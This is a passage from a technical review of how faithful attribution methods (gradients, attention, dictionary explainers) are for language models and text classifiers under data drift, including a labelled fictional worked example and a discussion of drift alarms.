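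Huang and Chan compute λᵢ by rescaling the match scores linearly so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If λᵢ were instead the model's own attention weight, the result would be the attention-weighted gradient with negative scores set to zero. Match scores of 8, 6 and 2 give attention weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, but rescaled weights of 1, 0.67 and 0. Huang and Chan want to spread importance over more tokens because the softmax function often puts nearly all the weight on a few. But the model did not use the rescaled weights, so the score no longer estimates a token's contribution to the logit. In a test that deleted tokens in order of importance, the original attention weights did better than the rescaled ones on Llama (0.284 against 0.269, higher is better) and about equally well on Mistral.

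Grad-ELLM is fast, taking 0.32 seconds per film review with Llama. Gradient-times-input took 0.63 seconds, and Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token's vectors at a time and measures how much the other positions change, took 45 seconds.

### Comparing methods at equal amounts of text

Huang and Chan evaluated the methods with a form of soft masking in which a token's score sets the chance that its whole embedding is kept. They measured how the masking changed the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because a text-generating model has no short list of labels.

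Soft masking favours methods with high scores throughout, and Huang and Chan measured how large this problem is on *IMDB* reviews with Llama.

| Scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient-times-input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM because they kept more words. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores for a text to a power α, chosen so that the scores average a target π. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 average 0.22. With α = 0.5 they become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.4. The ranking stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

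The correction fixes the average score but not the spread. A method with scores close to 0 and 1 keeps nearly the same words in every random draw, while one with flat scores keeps different words each time. Here too, a baseline of shuffled scores would control for both the average and the spread.

The table gives averages over five datasets, three for classification and two for longer answers. Higher is better.

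| Scores | Sufficiency, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Raw attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
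| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |

Grad-ELLM had the highest comprehensiveness on all three models, but gradient-times-input had slightly higher sufficiency on all three. Grad-ELLM's lead in comprehensiveness on Llama 8B depends on one dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 and gradient-times-input scored 2.20. Scores above 1 mean that removing the important words changed the output more than blanking the whole text did. On the other four datasets, the two methods were nearly tied at 0.550 and 0.549, and raw attention scored higher than both at 0.567.

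Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, using the setting that scored best on these same tests. They ran most of the other methods with default settings, so part of Grad-ELLM's lead may come from this tuning.

The ranking changed again when Huang and Chan repeated the comparison with the attention weights frozen at their values for the full text. Normally, the model redistributes its attention among the remaining words when some are removed. With the weights frozen, gradient-times-input beat Grad-ELLM on sufficiency for both of the smaller models and on comprehensiveness for Llama (0.523 against 0.500).

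The large advantage of attention-based scores on BERT does not clearly carry over to text-generating models. Gradient-times-input compares better with the alternatives here than it did on BERT, but its comprehensiveness is still no better than random on two of the three models. Most methods also beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. This casts doubt on heat maps that highlight a few words, although Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models need more context to do the task.

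### Fifty random rationales per text

A small lead over random scores could be luck, so Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each rationale with 50 random ones of the same length. They keep the top 20% of tokens, remove or replace the rest, and count how many of the random rationales preserve the prediction less well. If 46 of the 50 do, the win rate is 92%. Chance is 50%, and they call a method faithful above 60%. The test covers only sufficiency, but unlike the random-baseline ratio, the win rate for a text doesn't depend on how the model responds to an empty input, as long as the full text gives the model more confidence than the empty input does.

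The experiments used seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two ways of removing the other 80% of the text. Deletion shortens the text. Infill replaces the missing tokens with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that reveal a label. A mask token, the usual choice for BERT, fails here because these models weren't trained with one. On film reviews, attention's win rate for GPT-2 was about 13% with placeholder tokens in the gaps and 60% with deletion.

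The table shows win rates in percent for four of the models. The task in e-SNLI is the same as in SNLI.

| Model | SST-2, attention, deletion | SST-2, attention, infill | SST-2, gradient, deletion | e-SNLI, attention, deletion | e-SNLI, attention, infill | e-SNLI, gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 52.7 | 42.4 | 86.4 | 42.6 | 83.7 |
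| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 51.5 | 46.0 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 53.9 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks very faithful with deletion but worse than chance with infill, while the gradient's win rate hardly changed (83.7 and 83.4). Switching from deletion to infill moved attention's win rate across a 55% threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and English dataset. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but infill gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

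With deletion, the gradient's win rate was below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations, and attention's was below 50% in four. In several film reviews, the rationales from Llama 3.1's gradient included the word "a" but left out adjectives such as "gorgeous", and they lost to all 50 random rationales. This may be because the first words in a decoder-only model feed into every later position, so a small change to them can affect a lot of computation.

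The wording of the prompt also affects the results. For GPT-2 on SST-2, the win rate for attention ranged from 43% to 73% across five phrasings of the same question. An organisation that rewrites its prompt should therefore test its explanations again, even if the model and the reviews stay the same.

Basu and Chakraborty also applied their test to BERT and reported the share of texts whose rationale was significantly better than random. On IMDB it was 57% for the gradient and 33% for attention, but on SST-2 it was 0% for both. The zeros are weaker evidence against the two methods than they appear, because the test may be unable to detect small shares. With 100 random rationales, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple testing covers all 500 texts, no text can count as significant unless at least 50 of them reach that value, so the reported share must be either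 zero or at least 10%.

With deletion, win rates for attention in six other languages ranged from 16% (GPT-2 on French) to 83% (Qwen on German). Win rates also vary with the dataset and the model, so these figures can't be read as differences between languages. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the original French reviews with machine translations of SST-2, GPT-2's win rate rose from 16% to 38%. Elsewhere they report 49% for GPT-2 on French with the same method and rationale length. For gradients, the French results ranged from 15% on GPT-2 to 73% on LFM2, another of the seven models.

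### Explanations as hints for a student

Removal tests disagree so often that some researchers prefer to test whether an explanation helps another model. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, did this for translation into English. They computed a map of scores between source and translated tokens for a trained teacher model. They then trained a student of the same size or smaller from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, multiplying the match scores in its encoder by the map. They rated each attribution method by how well the student reproduced the teacher's translations.

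The table gives BLEU scores, which measure the overlap of word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The teacher is Marian-MT, a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers.

| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |
| Gradient-times-input | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| Gradient norm | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
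| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient-times-input at the last encoder layer | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Raw attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value Zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

The same product of gradient and activation was more useful at the encoder's last layer than at the embeddings. This fits the earlier suggestion that gradients lose quality as they pass back through many layers. With mBART, a teacher twice as deep as Marian-MT, gradient-times-input gained only 2.1 points on German human translations, compared with 7.9 for Marian-MT. All gradient scores in this study are norms, so the comparison doesn't test whether signs are right.

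The ranking has a serious flaw as a measure of faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compute each map from the finished translation and give it to the student at test time, so the map can reveal something about the answer. They acknowledge this and treat the scores only as relative. Random maps lowered BLEU by two to three points, which shows that the student needs meaningful maps. But the most useful map may not be the most faithful one, because a map could also help by revealing more about the translation.

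The design probably favours attention too, since the student receives the map through its own attention. The researchers also trained another transformer to predict the maps. The better it predicted a method's top three source tokens, the more that method tended to help students, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97. They conclude that a student benefits from maps it can imitate. The ranking of methods also changed when they inserted the maps where the decoder reads the source sentence. For French human translations, integrated gradients then raised BLEU by 4.7 points and attention lowered it by 7.2.

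### Dictionaries trained on older text

None of these studies compared a generative model's gradient attributions on familiar text with those on text from after its training period. Many of their test texts are old. The *IMDB* reviews date from 2011 or earlier, so Llama 3.1 may well have seen them in training.

The nearest evidence on shift concerns a different kind of explanation. Researchers record the activations h at one layer of a language model and train a small network, the explainer, to rebuild them from a few components:

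h ≈ Wz + b.

The columns of W form a dictionary of directions, and z is mostly zeros, so only a few directions are active for any one token. An explanation then consists of the active components, or features, that contributed most to the output.

The explainer learned its dictionary of directions from older text, so the dictionary can go out of date. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* traces the failure to a rotation of the directions the model uses. For example, if activations used to lie along one dictionary direction and new text rotates them by 30 degrees, the old direction captures only cos² 30° = 75% of their squared length.

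For real models, the researchers compared the 64 most important directions in the dictionary with those in the activations. The distance between the two sets is 0 if they span the same space and 11.3 if they have nothing in common. For one explainer of GPT-2, the distance was 5.9 on the kind of text used in training, 6.2 on web text from after GPT-2's training cutoff, 9.8 on financial filings and 10.0 on prompts designed to provoke false statements. Later text was a much smaller shift than a new domain, as it was for word meanings.

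The repair needs about 2,000 recorded activations from the new text and no labels. It first rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then usually adjusts the individual columns to reconstruct the new activations better. The part that computes z stays fixed, so the same features are active as before. The repair takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 39 minutes and about four hours for retraining the explainer.

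The table shows a form of comprehensiveness before and after the repair, based on how far the logit falls when the 32 most important features are removed. The two types of explainer are sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from its input.

| Model and explainer | Later web text | Financial filings | Prompts that provoke false statements |
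|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | 1.017 → 1.494 | 1.025 → 1.618 | 0.737 → 0.963 |
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.796 → 0.871 | 0.667 → 0.809 | 1.134 → 1.303 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 1.091 → 1.354 | 0.828 → 1.652 | 1.021 → 1.693 |
| Pythia-1.4B, sparse autoencoder | 1.536 → 1.677 | 1.690 → 1.946 | 1.425 → 1.885 |

Every score rose, and on later web text the repair beat full retraining in three of the four rows and nearly matched it in the fourth (1.677 against 1.681). But the researchers chose the repair's settings separately for each kind of shift, partly by the same score on held-out data. The main comparison also has no scores for familiar text, so it doesn't show how much the shift had reduced faithfulness.

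The rotation is less closely related to faithfulness than the theory suggests. For the GPT-2 transcoder on prompts that provoke false statements, rotating the dictionary without adjusting its columns reduced the distance to zero, yet comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. For the GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, however, the researchers selected rotation alone. On the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, the full repair raised comprehensiveness only from 0.789 to 0.794.

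For gradient attribution, the repair matters only in tools that score dictionary features instead of words, because recomputing the gradient does not correct an old dictionary.

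## Checking explanations on drifting data, step by step

A company that runs a text classifier and shows users its attributions can test those attributions on its own newer data. The eight steps in the table combine published tests with proposals that still need testing on drifting text.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State which question about explanations and change to answer | Proposal, based on the published distinction between faithfulness and stability |
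| 2. Split the data by date | Published: Zhao and colleagues |
| 3. Record accuracy, confidence and label shares for each period | Accuracy: Zhao and colleagues; using confidence and label shares to interpret faithfulness: proposal |
| 4. Compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness with fixed settings | Published: Zhao and colleagues |
| 5. Compare with many random rationales and give an interval | Many random rationales: Basu and Chakraborty; an interval for each period's ratio: proposal |
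| 6. Compare texts of similar confidence | Proposal |
| 7. Plant known clues in newer text | Published for familiar text by Bastings and colleagues; proposal for newer text |
| 8. Keep, recompute or withdraw the explanations | Recomputing after a model update: Ozechi, on payment records; the thresholds: proposal |

This example uses a fictional shop and invented figures to show how the steps work. The shop trained BERT to label reviews positive or negative, using reviews from 2022 to 2024. The shop shows the seller each review with 10% of the words highlighted, chosen by the attention-weighted gradient.

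### Question, periods and basic figures (steps 1 to 3)

The shop still uses the same classifier and computes a new heat map for every review, so it needs to check whether these heat maps are faithful to the classifier on newer text.

A shop that has retrained its classifier would also need to compare the old and new classifiers' explanations, using a classifier retrained on the old data as a control.

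When the shop trained its classifier, it held back 2,000 reviews from January to June 2024. It now draws 2,000 reviews from the same months of 2025 and 2,000 from the same months of 2026. Using the same months each year keeps seasonal products from looking like a trend. The shop also records where each review came from, because reviews imported from a new website can look like a change in language.

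People then label 500 reviews from each period. The shop can't rely on the classifier's confidence instead, because estimating how much performance has fallen on unlabelled new data is infeasible without further assumptions (*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, 2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Average confidence | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
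| Share of negative reviews | 30% | 34% | 52% |

With 500 labels, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so there is no sign of a decline. But confidence has fallen and the share of negative reviews has risen sharply. Either change could affect the faithfulness scores even if the heat maps are as good as before.

### Scores and random rationales (steps 4 and 5)

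Before computing anything, the shop writes down every setting that can change a score, including which logit to explain, which layer to use, how to treat signs and word fragments, how to remove words, and how long the rationale should be. It replaces removed words with mask tokens, one of the two methods that Hase and colleagues recommend. It tests rationales containing 10% of the words because that is the share highlighted for sellers. An average over several lengths could hide a failure at 10%.

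The shop computes sufficiency and comprehensiveness for both the attention-weighted gradient and gradient-times-input. If only one method's scores get worse, that method is the likely cause. If both methods' scores get worse, the cause is more likely to be the classifier or the test.

For every review, the shop also draws 100 random rationales of the same length. With 2,000 reviews and two tests, this takes 400,000 runs of the classifier per period. The shop then divides the method's average score by the average random score. Averaging the ratios of individual reviews would be a mistake, because a review with a score of 0.30 and a random score of 0.001 would have a ratio of 300 and dominate the average.

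The shop uses the bootstrap to get an interval. It draws 2,000 reviews from the period's test set with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the ratio. It does this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the ratios as the interval. Reviews of the same product resemble each other, so it is safer to draw products at random and include all the reviews of each one than to draw single reviews.

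| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, highlighted words | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensiveness, random words | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.03 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 2.3 to 2.7 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.97 to 1.09 |

In 2026 the ratio is at chance, although accuracy is the same as in 2024. The sufficiency ratio also falls, from 1.6 to 1.0, and the comprehensiveness ratio of gradient-times-input falls from 1.3 to 1.0.

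In the raw scores, removing the highlighted words affects the classifier about as much as before, but removing random words now has nearly the same effect, which explains the change. A shop that tracked only the first row of the table would have missed this. The drop on FactCheck may have had the same cause, but Zhao and colleagues did not publish the scores for removing random words.

### Texts of similar confidence (step 6)

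The 2026 ratio could be lower only because the classifier has low confidence on more reviews. To check this, the shop sorts the reviews into bands by confidence and compares the comprehensiveness ratios within each band.

| Confidence | Share of reviews, 2024 | Share of reviews, 2026 | Ratio, 2024 | Ratio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 10% | 30% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 30% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
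| Above 0.95 | 60% | 30% | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The ratio falls in every band. If the 2026 reviews had the same mix of confidence levels as those from 2024, their overall ratio would be 1.06 instead of 1.03, so lower confidence explains almost none of the drop.

The shop repeats the comparison separately for reviews that the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative. This matters because the classifier may label an empty input "positive". Removing any words from a negative review would then push the prediction towards "positive", and a larger share of negative reviews would raise the score of random words. The ratio is close to 1.0 in both groups, so the label mix does not explain the drop either.

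Matching by confidence is imperfect because classifiers can become overconfident on unfamiliar text. A prediction with 0.97 confidence may be less likely to be correct in 2026 than in 2024. If the labelled samples are large enough, the shop can check whether accuracy within each confidence band has stayed the same.

### Planted clues (step 7)

The removal tests may be the problem, since a classifier that handles missing words poorly will react to almost any removal. The shop therefore adds a test that removes no words. It trains a copy of its classifier on the old reviews plus some in which a planted token determines the label, then inserts the same tokens into reviews from 2024 and 2026.

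The copy must first be shown to follow the planted token in nearly all reviews from both periods, because if it ignored the token in 2026 reviews, a low attribution score there would be correct. In the example, the copy passes this check, and the attention-weighted gradient ranks the planted token first in 93% of the 2024 reviews and 91% of the 2026 ones. The newer text therefore doesn't prevent the method from finding a single decisive word. But the result applies to a copy of the classifier and to an unusually simple clue, so it doesn't show that the heat maps on ordinary 2026 reviews are faithful.

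A test that takes less work uses the deployed classifier. The shop inserts a word such as "awful" into newer reviews, keeps the reviews where this clearly changes the logit, and checks whether the heat map highlights the word. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses a similar edit to test attributions for a model's internal features. It first requires that inserting a sentiment word moves the measured output in the right direction, because a measurement that misses such an obvious change cannot support any claim about faithfulness. It then tests how well each attribution method separates the features that responded to the edit from those that did not, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Applying this idea to words in newer reviews is a proposal.

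### The decision (step 8)

The shop should set its decision rule before it sees the results. It could, for example, keep the heat maps if the intervals for both ratios lie entirely above 1.2 and the planted token ranks first almost as often as before. The 1.2 threshold has no published basis, and a company whose users act on the highlighted words may want a stricter one.

Recomputing helps when a stored explanation comes from an older classifier. Ozechi recommends regenerating explanations after every model update if people need an accurate account of current decisions, but allows old ones as a secondary aid to diagnosis. Recomputing also helps when someone has accidentally changed a setting, such as the baseline texts for GradientSHAP.

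Neither applies to the shop, whose heat maps are already fresh. Sellers assume that highlighted words matter more than the others, but the shop has no good evidence of this for the 2026 reviews, so it withdraws their heat maps. It keeps those from 2025, when the ratio was still 2.2 and the interval for sufficiency was also above 1.2. It can also keep showing the classifier's predictions, since accuracy has held.

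The next task is to find out why removing random words has such a large effect. If the shop retrains its classifier, it has to repeat the procedure. If it tries other attribution methods instead, it should choose one using half of the 2026 reviews and confirm the result on the other half, because the method that scores best on one sample does so partly by chance.

### Alarms based on attributions

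Repeating all these tests every week would take a lot of work. Some monitoring methods instead track the attributions and send an alert when they change, which requires no new labels.

Castle, Schwarzenberg and Pourvali, in *Detecting Covariate Drift with Explanations*, compute gradient-times-input scores for a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones. They then compare the two sets of scores with a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

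MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If the averages are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, the result is 0.18. To test whether this is large, the software repeatedly pools the two samples, splits them at random and recomputes the value. It raises an alarm if at most 5% of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original.

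On images of handwritten digits and on *IMDB* reviews, this test generally needed about a tenth as many samples as tests on the inputs or on the model's output probabilities. The text experiment used DistilBERT and samples of 10 to 500 reviews. Every review in the shifted sample was adversarial, meaning that software had altered its words to fool a classifier. A shift to ordinary newer reviews may be much harder to detect. Castle and colleagues describe their results as initial.

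Comparing scores position by position can trigger an alarm in text when every review gains a new greeting at the start, because the greeting shifts all the other words. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) measured a similar problem in graphs (networks of nodes and edges) in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change a graph, but it moved a statistic tied to node numbers by 0.69. Grouping edges by their role in the graph reduced that change to zero.

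They also divided each edge's importance by how often the edge occurs. The equivalent for text would be to compare each word's average score per occurrence. If "late" scores 0.5 wherever it appears, and the share of reviews containing it rises from 5% to 20%, its total score quadruples while its average stays the same.

Haug and colleagues avoid computing attributions at all. Their method, CDLEEDS, is for models that keep learning from a stream of data. It tracks the prediction minus a baseline value, which for some attribution methods equals the sum of the scores. CDLEEDS works as follows:

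1. Group similar inputs into clusters.
2. For each cluster, store the prediction minus the baseline for up to 200 recent inputs.
3. Compare the average of the older half with that of the newer half, using a t-test.
4. If the difference is significant, mark the explanations for that cluster as out of date.

On four tabular datasets, recomputing explanations only when CDLEEDS detected a change or moved an input to another cluster avoided 56% to 96% of the recalculations. The resulting scores differed from fully up-to-date ones by 0.10 to 0.45 on average. Haug and colleagues call these errors negligible because some scores were as large as 17.5 or −24, but comparing the average error with the largest scores may understate its relative size for a typical feature. As a general drift detector, CDLEEDS averaged 0.58 on a combined measure of missed changes and false alarms, compared with 0.56 for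 the best existing methods.

The method can also miss a change. If one word's score falls from 3 to 1 while another's rises from 1 to 3, their sum stays the same. The method is of little use to the shop because a fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same review, so an alarm would reflect different reviews in the cluster or a moving baseline.

Sengupta and colleagues define a reliability index, 1/(1 + Δ), with versions for noise, duplicated features, model updates, changes in the data and changes over time. In the version for changed data, Δ is the distance between the average explanations for the old and new data. If two features have average scores of 0.4 and 0.2 in the old data and 0.1 and 0.6 in the new data, the Euclidean distance is 0.5 and the index is 0.67. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the distance to 5 and lower the index to 0.17, so an index based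 on Euclidean distance depends on the scale of the scores. The main experiments tested every version except the one for changed data, and they used brain signals, movement data, electricity demand and images, but no text.

The results for the time version show that a high index is not enough. In one comparison, gradient-times-input scored 0.21, while a method that always gave the same explanation scored 1.0. Yet a simple model built on the features that gradient-times-input ranked highest explained 87% of the variation in the target, while one built on the constant method's features explained none. On the electricity data, random scores had a published index of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for integrated gradients.

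### Changed attributions can be faithful

All these alarms detect change, but even a faithful explanation should change when the inputs do. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give an example with the model f = x₁ + x₂. In the old data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The outputs keep the same distribution, but the attributions do not.

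Gradient-times-input gives x₁ an average score of 0.5 in the old data and 1.5 in the new. With enough samples, a test on these scores will detect this change. But the attributions are perfectly faithful in both periods, because the model is linear and each score exactly equals the effect of setting that input to zero.

An alarm can even go off because the explanations are working well. Szandala and Raczkowski trained graph classifiers that could recognise a class from either of two patterns, then gradually removed one pattern and later the other. The explanations shifted to the remaining pattern while the predictions were still good. Across four kinds of gradual change, the alarm came a median of 8 to 14.5 time steps before the model's error guarantee failed. If the shop's reviewers stopped writing ratings such as "4/10", the classifier might rely on "dull" instead. Faithful heat maps would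 then highlight "dull" more often and trigger an alarm.

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful either, because a method that always highlights the same kinds of words may never trigger one. It also doesn't show that the predictions are still good. When Szandala and Raczkowski made the background of their graphs denser, the error guarantee failed in all 30 runs, but the alarm based on lost importance never went off. A second alarm, based on how importance was distributed, went off in 29 of the runs.

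Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found a similar gap on criminal-justice records after adding noise to age and race. The model's false positive rate for the protected group rose from 37.8% to 70.4%, while the explanations stayed largely stable and age was absent from the top five features before and after. The explanations may have been faithful throughout, since they describe how the model used each record, not whether its prediction was right. The shop should therefore run the procedure on a fixed schedule, and earlier if an attribution alarm goes off.
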